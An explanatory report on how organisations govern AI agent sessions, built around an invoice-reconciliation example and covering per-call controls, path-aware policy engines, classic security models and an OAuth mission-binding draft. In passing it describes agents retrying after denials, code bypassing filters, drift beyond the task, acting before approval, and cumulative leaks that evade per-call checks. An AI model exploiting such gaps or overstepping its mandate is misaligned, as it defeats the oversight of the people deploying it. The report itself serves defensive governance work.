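# Accountability for AI agents over a whole session of actions

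## What a session is and how single calls are governed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses a series of actions to carry out a task a person describes in ordinary words. The agent might read files, query a database, change a record or send an email, and the model chooses each action after it receives the result of the previous one. A session is one connected run of an agent that starts with a person's request and includes the agent's context and actions.

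Most rules for AI use date from when a person sent one request and a model returned one answer. Accountability, the duty of a named person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, was fairly easy to assign then, because the person who asked also read the answer and decided what to do with it. With an agent, dozens or hundreds of further decisions come between the request and the outcome, and the model makes most of them. Governing a session means keeping all those decisions within what the person asked for, and knowing afterwards who is accountable for the result.

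### Model calls, tool calls and the loop

A model call is one request to a model and the one response it returns. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, describes each text request in its developer guide as "independent and stateless", meaning that by default nothing carries over from one request to the next. A model appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with every new request, or has OpenAI's servers store and attach them.

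A tool call is an action the model asks for in structured form, such as sending an email or changing a record, which other software carries out. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and the details it needs, and the model can respond with a tool's name and the details filled in. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the exchange in five steps:

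1. The application sends a request with a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the output back in a second request.
5. The model returns a final answer or more tool calls.

OpenAI's examples of what a tool might do include refunding lost orders. The third step matters most for governance, because the software that carries out an action can also block it. However, Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, so one request can set off several searches before the developer's application receives anything it could check.

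When the fifth step produces more tool calls, the exchange becomes a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software adds the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that message, and the prompt grows with each one.

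The model also decides when to stop, and it can stop without finishing the task. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's Copilot command-line agent, lists one signal for the end of the loop and a separate, optional one for when the model considers the task complete. If the agent is running unattended and the model stops without the second signal, the software inserts a message in the user's place telling it to continue, so a session's transcript can contain a user instruction that no user wrote.

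### An example: the third-quarter invoices

A finance manager types a request to an agent: reconcile the third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. The agent can reach the company's accounting system, its contract folder and its email. The session might run like this:

1. The agent reads the invoices for July to September in the accounting system.
2. It reads the payment records, matches them to the invoices and finds several that disagree.
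3. It starts a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the job, to check one freight vendor's charges.
4. The sub-agent opens the contract folder, reads the contracts of several freight companies and reports that the vendor overcharged on two invoices.
5. The agent posts a ledger entry of $480 to correct the first invoice.
6. It posts a second entry, of $310, to correct the other.
7. It drafts an email telling the vendor about the corrections. The software asks the finance manager to approve the email, the manager agrees, and the email goes out.
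8. It writes a summary for the manager and stops.

At step 5 the model only writes a short block of structured text containing the name of the ledger tool, the vendor, the invoice number and the amount. The accounting system posts the entry and returns a confirmation, which goes into the next model call along with everything before it. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a sub-agent returns only its final response, so after step 4 the main agent would have the finding about the overcharge but not the contract pages it came from.

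A session's execution path is the ordered list of its steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) bases its account of governance on this path because nobody can write it down in advance. The same request on another day might produce no sub-agent and no email. The paper reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

Eight steps is fairly short for a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts from the user, and each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study left out runs with no user present, which Anthropic says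 make up a substantial share of activity.

Most uninterrupted stretches of work are still brief. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, which show a median stretch of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

There is also evidence that people are present when businesses use AI. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used data from Ramp, a corporate card company, to see when that use happens. Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data support the claim that employees start the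 work better than the claim that they supervise it, since the weekday pattern could look the same even if nobody read the hundred actions an agent took between two prompts.

### Controls built for single calls

Five kinds of control were in place before agents became common and still operate during a session. They mostly work on one call at a time.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes usage policies, which cover what people may do with the company's products, from the Model Spec, which covers how the model should behave. The Spec includes some guidance for agents, such as minimizing irreversible actions. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. In the invoice session, the model can take the contracts into account when it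 drafts the email only to the extent that the software has sent it that history.

Developers and users add their own rules in the prompt, such as the $500 limit. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction makes a violation less likely but does not prevent one. The instruction can also be lost during the session. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a session nears that maximum, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its agent-building kit that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software adds to every request. A finance manager who typed the $500 limit once, in the opening message, has probably not done this, so the limit may be lost.

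Content filters check the text of a single step for things like personal data, hate speech or misinformation. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a filter can catch a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the agent read confidential deal data before sending it. If the email at step 7 quoted a rival freight company's rate, which the sub-agent found at step 4, the filter would check only the text of a polite email containing a price. Texts that the filter has already passed or blocked do not affect its next check. Some filters also run inside the agent's own program, and an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them.

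Access tokens are credentials that software presents to a service with each request. A token carries permissions, such as reading invoices, writing to the ledger or sending mail. An agent whose token lacks the mail permission cannot send mail through that service. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey the field and find that the emerging industry standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another offer only coarse-grained permissions. A coarse permission to write to the ledger covers both a $480 entry and a $48,000 entry, unless the accounting system has its own limit.

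The token lasts beyond the call, but it doesn't record what the agent has done with it. Agent-building kits add finer controls. Anthropic's kit lets developers approve some tools in advance, block others, and write rules for particular commands. When the software denies a tool call, the model gets a rejection message and typically tries another way. A check that looks at each call separately has no record that the new attempt follows a refusal.

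Rate limits cap how many requests, or how much text, an account may send in a given period. They count across calls, but only by volume, and the count resets when the period ends. An agent that posts two wrong ledger entries in an hour stays far below such a limit.

Anthropic's kit has caps that come closer to governing a whole session. A developer can limit the number of passes through the loop or the total spending, including spending by sub-agents. Spending can slightly exceed the cap, because the cost of a response is known only after the response arrives. A more important limitation is that the cap covers only the cost of running the model, so a $5 cap does not enforce a $500 limit on ledger adjustments.

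Request logs record the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, though a developer can turn this off with one setting. It keeps responses longer if they belong to a stored conversation. Some customers arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data. Bolin says that supporting these customers is one reason Codex sends the full history with each request instead of storing it on OpenAI's servers. A complete record of their sessions has to come from another source, such as the log that GitHub's agent writes to disk for each session.

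For the invoice session, a request log would hold the tool call at step 5 and the confirmation one call later. The manager approved the email through the application, so the log would include the approval only if the application passed it on to the model. If the session ran in early October and the company relied on the 30-day default, the entries would be gone well before an auditor arrived at year's end.

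The manager's request appears in the log and in the model's context as one message among many. Apart from the model itself, nothing in these five controls compares later steps with that request. This is partly why several critics think per-call checks cannot govern agents, even when combined.

### What a session has to carry

Someone can answer for a session only if a task description, the constraints, the approvals and an accountable party stay attached to it throughout.

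A description of the task lets a reviewer judge whether writing to a vendor was part of reconciling invoices. The constraints here are the $500 limit and the third quarter, and they need to be stated more precisely than the manager stated them. For example, entries of $480 and $310 are within the limit if it applies to each adjustment, but exceed it if it applies to the total.

Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. The manager's agreement at step 7 is an example. Each session must have a named accountable party, which might be the finance manager or the company as deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to work under its own authority. A mandate consists of the task, its limits, the name of the person who approved it and an end date. It can outlast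 a session or expire during one.

Authorisation determines whether an agent may take an action, while accountability determines who has to explain the action and bear its consequences. Suppose the $480 entry at step 5 corrects the wrong invoice. The entry was authorised, because the agent had permission to write to the ledger and the amount was under the limit, but the books are still wrong and somebody has to explain that to the auditor. Conversely, Zhou and Zhang stress that an agent can complete its task and still have gone beyond the authority the user gave it.

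An agent session is also different from a login session. A login session starts when a person or program proves its identity to a service, and it ends at logout or when a timer runs out. The invoice agent may need three login sessions at once, for the accounting system, the contract folder and the mail server. One company account might stay logged in while dozens of agent sessions run under it. Anthropic's kit also lets a developer resume an agent session later with its full context, or split it into two branches, whether or not the original logins are still valid. If the agent works through the finance manager's own account, the accounting system's login records will show that the manager's account posted $480 on a certain morning, but not that an agent did it or what the manager had asked for.

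## Why checking each call separately misses violations

A check on a single tool call can find a violation only if the call itself shows it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls such violations local and distinguishes them from cumulative ones. Sending a file to someone the policy rules out is a local violation, because the recipient's name is in the call. A cumulative violation depends on earlier steps. For example, an agent might send out a file that it assembled from raw invoice records several steps before. The recipient may be permitted, and the file may look like an ordinary report.

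Suppose two sessions end with the same call, but earlier steps make that call a violation in one session and acceptable in the other. A check that receives only the call has no basis for treating the two differently, so whether it blocks both or allows both, it gets one wrong. This is true even if a very capable model does the checking.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a rule-based guard for tool calls and tests it without its rules about combinations of calls. The guard still judged single calls correctly, but it failed on cases where several calls together caused the violation.

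### Four kinds of violation

The most familiar violation that separate checks miss is a forbidden combination of permitted actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of reading confidential data and then sending an email outside the company, which a content filter misses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that an attacker who manipulates an agent can exploit this gap without exceeding the agent's permissions. People have also misused AI models by splitting harmful work into requests that each look harmless.

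The steps of a violation can belong to different agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that works the result into a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each agent does its ordinary job, and none has to be malicious. The sales agent receives a budget report with no record that some figures came from payroll, so even a full history of that agent's own actions would not reveal the leak. The same thing can happen when one agent works across several applications. A phone number might go from the contacts list into a calendar note, and later from there into an email.

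Chen and colleagues call these session-level action risks, a category that also includes agents acting outside their role, such as a scheduling agent that calls a contacts service it has no permission to use, and high-impact actions such as deletions and payments. A per-call check can catch many of these other risks, but finding the payroll leak takes a record that covers all three agents.

Small amounts can also add up to a violation. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to post adjustments under $500. It misreads a contract and posts 40 entries of $490. Each entry passes the check because it is under the limit, but together they move $19,600.

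Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Allow, Global Deny* with a calendar assistant whose user had consented to share only a limited amount of information in total. Running on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B with no guard, the assistant shared too much in 22 of 60 runs, although every action was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the assistant's declared purpose, it still shared too much in 20 of 60 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A guard that kept a running total left no violations and blocked none of the harmless runs. However, a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. Checking each action separately can miss these violations whichever model runs the assistant, but how often they occur depends on the model.

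Sometimes each action is acceptable but the order is wrong. An agent might email a vendor and only then ask the finance manager to approve the email. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) measured a closely related failure in research models, which asked the user for information or permission and then acted in the same turn, before the user could answer. In one trained model, 87.8% of the turns that contained both a question and a tool call included a call that depended on the missing answer. The problem appeared in 98 of the 100 tasks. The base model, before this training, did it in 4 of 800 runs, so training with a different aim can introduce this behavior. A language model classified the calls, and a human reviewer agreed with its classification on 118 of 120.

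Enforcing a rule about the order of tool calls requires a record of earlier calls. *Sapien* (2026) describes a language for writing such rules as policies that specify which sequences of calls are permitted. Software allows a new call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence.

The last kind is drift, a gradual departure from the task. The invoice agent might read a freight contract to check a charge, compare the rates with those of other carriers, notice that the vendor is expensive, and write to a rival for a quote. Each step follows naturally from the one before, but asking for a quote has nothing to do with reconciling invoices. The message to the rival looks reasonable compared with the previous step but out of place compared with the manager's original request, so whether a check detects the drift depends largely on which comparison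 it makes. Even if it uses the original request, somebody has to decide how much departure to allow. Kaptein and colleagues list drift as an open problem because every step can stay below the level that triggers an intervention.

### The policies-on-paths framework

Kaptein and colleagues turn the argument about sequences into a formal framework. Their paper reports no experiments, and it describes a product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with.

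The framework starts from the execution path, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each step has a type, an input and an output. The type is a model call, a tool call or a delegation, in which the agent passes part of its authority to another agent that then produces its own path. Before each new action, a policy engine evaluates the policies that apply. A policy engine is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against rules and allows it, blocks it or asks for approval. Each policy is a function:

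π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

It has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, along with its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far.
- s\* is the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which confidential data.

The function outputs the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same score and an auditor can recompute a decision later.

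For most policies, the engine can keep a short list of facts about the path instead of the whole path. This list, called the session state, might include the number of steps, the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, and whether someone has given approval. The shared record Σ covers cases that can't be decided from one agent's path alone. For example, a bank may have an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. If the advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help, the policy engine needs a record of which side each agent is on and what each has read.

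Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. Its policy returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 otherwise. It does not use the path, the action's input or the shared record, so if the invoice agent may write to the ledger, the policy returns 0 for an entry of any size. A policy that also limits each entry to $500 uses the input, but it still does not use the path.

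A policy that limits the total has to use the path. It adds the proposed amount to the sum of the earlier entries and returns 1 if the result is over the limit. With a $2,000 limit, four entries of $490 would pass, totaling $1,960, and the engine would block the fifth. If the sum restarts with each session, though, the agent could post another $1,960 in a new one, so the sum may belong in the shared record instead.

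Several policies can apply to the same action. The framework combines their scores into a single score, v:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₘ)

This is meant to be the probability that the action violates at least one of the policies. Two of the paper's example policies apply to the email to the freight vendor at step 7 of the invoice session. The first policy covers leaks. If the action sends something outside the company, the policy's score is the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has read, divided by the top of the scale. The second limits session length, with a score that rises steadily to 1 at a maximum number of steps. Suppose contracts rate 3 on a scale of 5, invoices rate 1, and the maximum is 50 steps. Anything the sub-agent reads counts towards the main agent's state. The table compares the actual session with one in which the sub-agent checked only invoices.

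| | After reading contracts | After reading only invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Leak policy | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Length policy, with six earlier steps | 6/50 = 0.12 | 6/50 = 0.12 |
| Combined score v | 1 − 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.648 | 1 − 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.296 |

The email could be identical in both cases. If the company pauses any action that scores over 0.5, it holds only the email in the first column for review. A third policy might require a manager's approval before anything leaves the company. It returns 0 if the manager has approved and 1 otherwise, and a 1 makes v equal to 1 whatever the other scores are.

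The framework then sets a goal for all the organisation's agents together, which is to get as much useful work as possible from them while keeping the expected sum of their sessions' final scores at or below a risk budget, B. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment. The goal makes the trade-off between useful work and violations explicit, since an engine that blocks every task has no violations but also gets no work done.

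### Problems with the score and the budget

The formula for v gives a true probability only if violations of different policies are independent. Suppose ten policies each return 0.1 for the same action. The formula gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If all ten scores depend on the same confidential file, so that the action violates either all of the policies or none, the true probability is 0.1. If no two violations can happen together, it is 1. In general, the true value lies between the largest single score and the sum of the scores.

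Overlap is likely because a leak policy and an information-barrier policy will often react to the same data. When they do, the formula overstates the risk. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, many low scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block.

The budget has a different problem, which is that it counts only the score at the last step. In the invoice session, the email goes out with a score of 0.648. The agent then writes its summary for the manager, which stays inside the company, so the leak policy returns 0 and the length policy returns 7/50. The budget therefore records 0.14 for the session and leaves out the email's score. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the score at any step already reflects the whole path, because every policy receives the whole path. But their leak policy returns 0 for any action that stays inside the company, whatever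 the agent sent out earlier. Adding up the scores from every step would keep the email in the calculation. If the probabilities are accurate, that sum is the expected number of violations, even if the violations aren't independent.

Blocked actions create the opposite error. When the engine ends a task, the task's final score is the score of the blocked action, so a violation the engine prevented can use as much of the budget as one it allowed.

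The scores also need to be accurate probabilities, and those from the length policy can be far off. A harmless session that ends at 0.14 would by itself exceed a budget of 0.1. For now, Kyvvu treats its scores as measures of severity. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem because it requires many recorded paths that people have labelled as violations or not.

These problems matter less when every policy returns either 0 or 1, because v is then 1 exactly when the action breaks at least one rule, and independence is irrelevant. Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be of this type. The central idea that a check should take the path into account therefore holds up better than the probabilities and the budget built on it.

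### Earlier models that keep a history

Decades before AI agents existed, computer security researchers were working on rules that depend on past actions. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule for financial analysts, who must not advise one company while holding inside information about a competitor. The model puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may no longer open Oil Company B's, but may still open a bank's. An analyst who started with Oil Company B would be barred from Oil Company A's files instead.

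The computer therefore has to record who has opened what, and Brewer and Nash use a table with a row for every user and a column for every file. Their second rule, on writing, prevents indirect leaks. Without it, one analyst could copy information from Oil Company A into a bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read it. The payroll leak in *OpenAgentFlow* is much the same problem, with agents in place of analysts.

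Brewer and Nash apply the wall to the human user and reject applying it to each combination of a user and a program, because someone could then read both oil companies' files by opening them in two different programs. A company that gave each sub-agent an empty history would create the same loophole.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) uses the example of invoice processing, which involves three jobs: entering the invoice, verifying it and authorising the payment. Separation of duty means that different people do these jobs, which makes fraud and error harder. A static version assigns each job to a fixed role, so a supervisor could never help by entering an invoice. Nash and Poland say that real offices don't work like that. A purchasing officer may enter invoices during a backlog, but must not verify the same ones.

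In the dynamic version, each invoice carries a label with a space for every type of transaction. When someone completes a transaction, the system writes that person's ID in the matching space. Users may perform a transaction only if they have permission for that type and their ID doesn't already appear in another space on the label. The system can also use the label to enforce the order of transactions, by refusing an authorisation while the verification space is empty.

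*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a more general account, covering any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider describes such rules with a security automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as the program runs. His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The machine starts in a "no file read" state, where sending is allowed. The first file read moves it to a "file read" state, where any attempt to send stops the program.

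Schneider proves that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at an identifiable step and cannot be repaired later. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on history are safety properties. Rules based on a running total are too, although the memory needed to store the sum can in principle grow without limit. Schneider thinks this rarely matters in practice, because real policies need only modest storage.

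In *The UCON<sub>ABC</sub> Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) describe a model in which using a resource can change the facts that later permission decisions depend on. Each use might reduce a prepaid balance, for example, or count towards a maximum of five uses a day. The system can also repeat its checks while access continues and cut off a user whose permission has been withdrawn.

Agents add a new difficulty because the model chooses its steps while the session is running. Nash and Poland could reserve a space on the label for each type of transaction because a commercial system had fairly few types and its designers knew them all. Nobody can list an agent's steps in advance, and an agent that can run code may create new ways to act.

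Schneider noted that a rule against sending works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. An agent that can write its own mail function may make that list out of date by the middle of a session. So Kaptein and colleagues say their guarantees depend on the agent staying inside an environment the policy engine controls.

The path may also lack the facts needed to judge an action. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers cases where these facts, such as how sensitive a document is or who may see it, are missing from the agent's context. If nobody has labelled the freight contracts as confidential, even a complete record of the session won't contain the sensitivity rating that the leak policy needs.

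### Violations that no single session shows

Some rules concern what an agent would have done if the facts had been different. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers a ten o'clock slot when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and an eleven o'clock slot when it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both cases, and either offer is acceptable by itself. But the choice between them depends on the confidential reason, so someone who understood the pattern could learn about the interview.

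The rule here is that the assistant must disclose the same things in any two runs where the request and the information it may use are the same. A single run can't break this rule, because a run always matches itself. So a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must accept every run, and it catches none of these violations. This is true whether the monitor checks single calls or whole paths. Schneider had reached a similar conclusion about information flow, which depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs.

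Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models on such pairs of runs. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth blocked something in 3 trials but also occasionally blocked harmless runs. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

These cases were artificial and don't show that agents often leak information this way. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers found no such leak in 80 scheduling episodes. But the artificial cases do show a limit of Kaptein and colleagues' framework, which judges one path at a time even when it uses facts from other agents. An organisation that wants to catch these leaks has to compare runs, live or in a later audit, or accept false alarms.

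### Whether narrower permissions would be enough

Much of this record-keeping might seem unnecessary if agents had less access. The company could give the invoice agent only the third-quarter invoices and the freight vendor's own contract, cap each ledger entry, and withhold the mail tool. The agent could not leak a rival's rate, because it would never see the rate and could not send it. The company would have no history to store and no complicated policy to get wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. Companies should apply this principle before tracking histories.

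It doesn't cover every task, though. The agent needed the contracts to find the overcharge and the mail tool to tell the vendor about it, and nobody knew which vendor's contract would matter until the agent had compared the invoices with the payments. Brewer and Nash examined what happens when a company replaces the wall with fixed permissions. Analysts lose their freedom to choose if the company assigns each of them one company per conflict class in advance, and they lose the wall's protection if it gives them access to everything. Fixed permissions also don't help a manager decide whether one analyst can safely cover for a sick colleague, because the answer depends on which files the first analyst has already read.

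Limits on totals cause a similar problem. To keep 40 entries within $2,000 using only a cap on each entry, the company would have to set the cap at $50, which would block the agent's legitimate $480 correction. A permission that expires after four entries would work better, but the system would have to count the entries, which is a form of the history tracking that Park and Sandhu describe.

Another option is to have one agent read the contracts and another write the email. This works if the first agent can pass on only an invoice number and the amount of the overcharge. If it can pass on any text it likes, the rival's rate may get through, just as the payroll figures did. Pandey and colleagues argue mainly for investment in monitors that compare runs and in later audits, but they also point out that the leak can't happen if the agent writes each message using only the information the message's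 purpose allows. For the scheduling assistant, that would be the list of free times. For leaks of this kind, limiting what the agent can see works better than any record of its actions, but the result loses whatever the hidden information would have added.

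## Recording the task, its limits and its approver

A policy engine can compare an agent's steps with its task only if the task is in a form that software can read. The finance manager's request about the third-quarter invoices is a sentence in ordinary language. A person or program has to turn it into a list of resources, actions, amounts and dates, and record who approved the result and when it expires.

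OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access, has no place for such a record. OAuth lets a person authorise software to use an account without handing over a password. An authorization server asks for the person's consent and then issues access tokens to the software. But McGuinness (2026) points out in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that nothing ties those tokens to the task the person approved. An agent can stay within the permissions of every token it holds while no longer doing what the person asked.

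McGuinness proposes a record called a Mission, which covers every part of a mandate. The proposal is an early individual draft, submitted on July 6, 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains OAuth. It expires on January 7, 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and none appears to have been published by early December.

### From a sentence to a set of permissions

The agent's software first sends the authorization server a structured description of the task, called the Mission Intent. McGuinness's worked example is almost the same as the finance manager's request, so it supplies most of the record for the invoice session.

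| Field | Entry for the invoice task | What the authorization server does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500 | Shows it to the approver and derives permissions from it |
| Resources | The accounting system's web address | Grants no permissions for any other resource |
| Constraints | Only invoices issued in the third quarter; only journal entries under $500 | Shows them to the approver and uses them to derive permissions |
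| Success criteria | All the invoices reconciled; a source invoice for every adjustment | Shows them to the approver and keeps them for audit |
| Purpose | A label for reconciliation work | Keeps it for audit |
| Expiry | December 31, 2026 | Issues no tokens after that date |
| Controls | A multi-factor login for the approver; at most 200 token issues | Enforces both |

Only the goal, the resources and the expiry are compulsory. The server must treat all the fields as an untrusted proposal, because they come from the agent's side. The draft doesn't specify how the agent's software turns the manager's sentence into these fields, so a language model might well fill them in. The manager never mentioned December 31 or the number 200, so those values had to come from somewhere else.

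The server then derives the permissions the task needs. The example has two:

- The agent may read invoices in the accounting system if their issue date falls between July 1 and September 30, 2026.
- The agent may write journal entries there of up to $500.00 each.

The agent may pass the permission to read on to sub-agents, but not the permission to write.

These permissions wouldn't be enough for the whole invoice session, which also used the contract folder and email. The Mission would need both as additional resources, with a permission to read contracts and another to send mail. The sub-agent read the contracts, so the agent would need to be allowed to pass that permission on. For the mail, the draft includes a standard constraint that limits recipients to one internet domain, but when the manager approved the task, nobody knew which vendor the agent would need to email.

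Each server derives permissions under its own policy, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same Intent. McGuinness recommends that the agent's software propose concrete permissions, which the server may narrow but not widen. In that case the same Intent and the same version of the policy must always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the derivation. A server may also use a model to help generate permissions from free text. That process isn't repeatable in the same way, so the server should disclose that it used a model and keep the inputs for later review.

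Even the worked example doesn't capture everything the manager asked for. The manager said "under $500", but the ceiling allows an entry of exactly $500.00. More seriously, the permission to write has no date limit, so an agent could post a $480 correction to an April invoice. The rule that every adjustment needs a source invoice appears only as a success criterion, and the draft forbids servers from using success criteria to limit authority. A server could add its own constraint tying each entry to a third-quarter invoice, if the accounting system can enforce it.

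### Consent and the two hashes

The server must show the approver the derived permissions, with the goal and limits as context. A consent screen that shows only the goal does not conform to the draft, because nothing guarantees that the permissions match the goal. The server must also visibly separate its own text from text the agent's software supplied, so that the approver doesn't mistake a cleverly worded goal for a permission. This gives the finance manager a chance to catch the missing date limit, although a missing limit is harder to notice than a wrong one.

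When the manager agrees, the server creates the Mission. The record includes:

- an identifier and the time of approval
- the Intent and the derived permissions
- the approver, the person the task is for, and the agent
- the version of the policy the server used to derive the permissions

The finance manager is both the approver and the person the task is for. If an administrator approved the task on the manager's behalf, the record would name the administrator as the approver and the manager as the person the task is for. The record has room for only one approver, so a company that requires two signatures must keep the second one elsewhere. After approval, only the Mission's state can change, which happens when someone revokes the Mission or it expires.

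Two hashes fix what the manager approved. A hash is a short string that a program computes from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. One hash covers the Intent and the other covers the permissions. The server computes each in the same way:

1. It wraps the data with a label for its type and the server's own address.
2. It writes the result in a standard form, with the field names in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always gives the same bytes.
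3. It applies SHA-256, a widely used hash function, and stores the output.

The label prevents anyone from passing off one hash as the other, and the address prevents anyone from moving an approved Mission to a different server. If someone later changed the $500 ceiling to $5,000, an auditor who recomputed the hash would get a different string.

The draft puts the hash of the permissions in every token but requires the hash of the Intent only in the server's record, so someone who could rewrite both the task description and its hash might leave no mismatch, unless another copy existed. McGuinness notes that the hashes don't prove that the approver understood the task or that the screen displayed it accurately. The hashes also fix a derivation in place even if it is bad.

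### What the token carries and what it leaves uncapped

The agent can now ask for access tokens. Each token carries the permissions, or a subset of them, along with the Mission's identifier, the address of the server that approved it and the hash of the permissions. The accounting system can check all of this without contacting the authorization server. If it finds a constraint it can't interpret, it must refuse the request. It should also log the Mission's identifier with every request, so that an auditor could trace the $480 entry to the task the manager approved and not just to the manager's account.

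The cap of 200 in the example limits how many times the authorization server issues tokens, including the first issue, each renewal and each token for a sub-agent. It does not limit what the agent does with them. The example token lasts 300 seconds, so an agent that posted one $500 entry per second would move $150,000 on a single token and use up only one of its 200 issues. The 40 wrong entries in the earlier example would also need only one token.

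With five-minute tokens, the cap limits a single agent to just under 17 hours of work if it uses the tokens one after another, but it doesn't limit how much money the agent can move. A manager who saw "200" and "$500" on the same consent screen might multiply them and conclude that the agent couldn't move more than $100,000. The draft says a deployment must not let the screen imply a limit that the deployment doesn't enforce.

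McGuinness deliberately left out cumulative limits because every limit in the base draft has a named party that enforces it, and an accounting system that works from the token alone has no information about the agent's earlier postings. An experimental companion draft covers budgets and the metering they need. The base draft also doesn't include a check on whether an action serves the goal. McGuinness considers it sufficient for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but says agents taking consequential actions need a separate layer that checks each action.

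### How limits get lost in translation

A correct record can still fail to constrain the agent if its limits don't reach the service that carries out the action. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The structured policy correctly records the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks only that the credential is genuine, so it would deliver anything to anyone. The agent can therefore send the summary to Bob even though every component has done its job correctly.

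Zhou and Zhang express what should hold instead as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put the policy into practice.
- E(M(P)) is everything those controls would allow to happen.
- α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, such as "sends the summary to Alice".
- ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows.

Every effect the controls allow must be one the policy allows. The controls may be stricter than the policy, though this blocks some useful work. The condition applies to what could happen, not just what has happened. If the policy allows an agent to write only to Alice but its credential also lets it write to Bob, the controls are unsound, even if the agent has only ever written to Alice.

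The Mission draft can fail this condition with older services, some of which read only the short permission labels that OAuth tokens may also carry. A label for writing journal entries can't include the $500 ceiling, so a service that reads only labels wouldn't enforce it. McGuinness acknowledges this and requires companies that rely on the ceiling to send these operations through a service that enforces it.

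The correction to an April invoice is a different problem, because there the condition holds. The manager consented to a policy whose permission had no date limit, and the controls allow nothing beyond that policy. Zhou and Zhang treat expressing the user's wishes correctly and preserving them during execution as separate obligations, and their condition covers only preserving them. The main safeguard for expressing them correctly is a person reading the permissions before agreeing to them.

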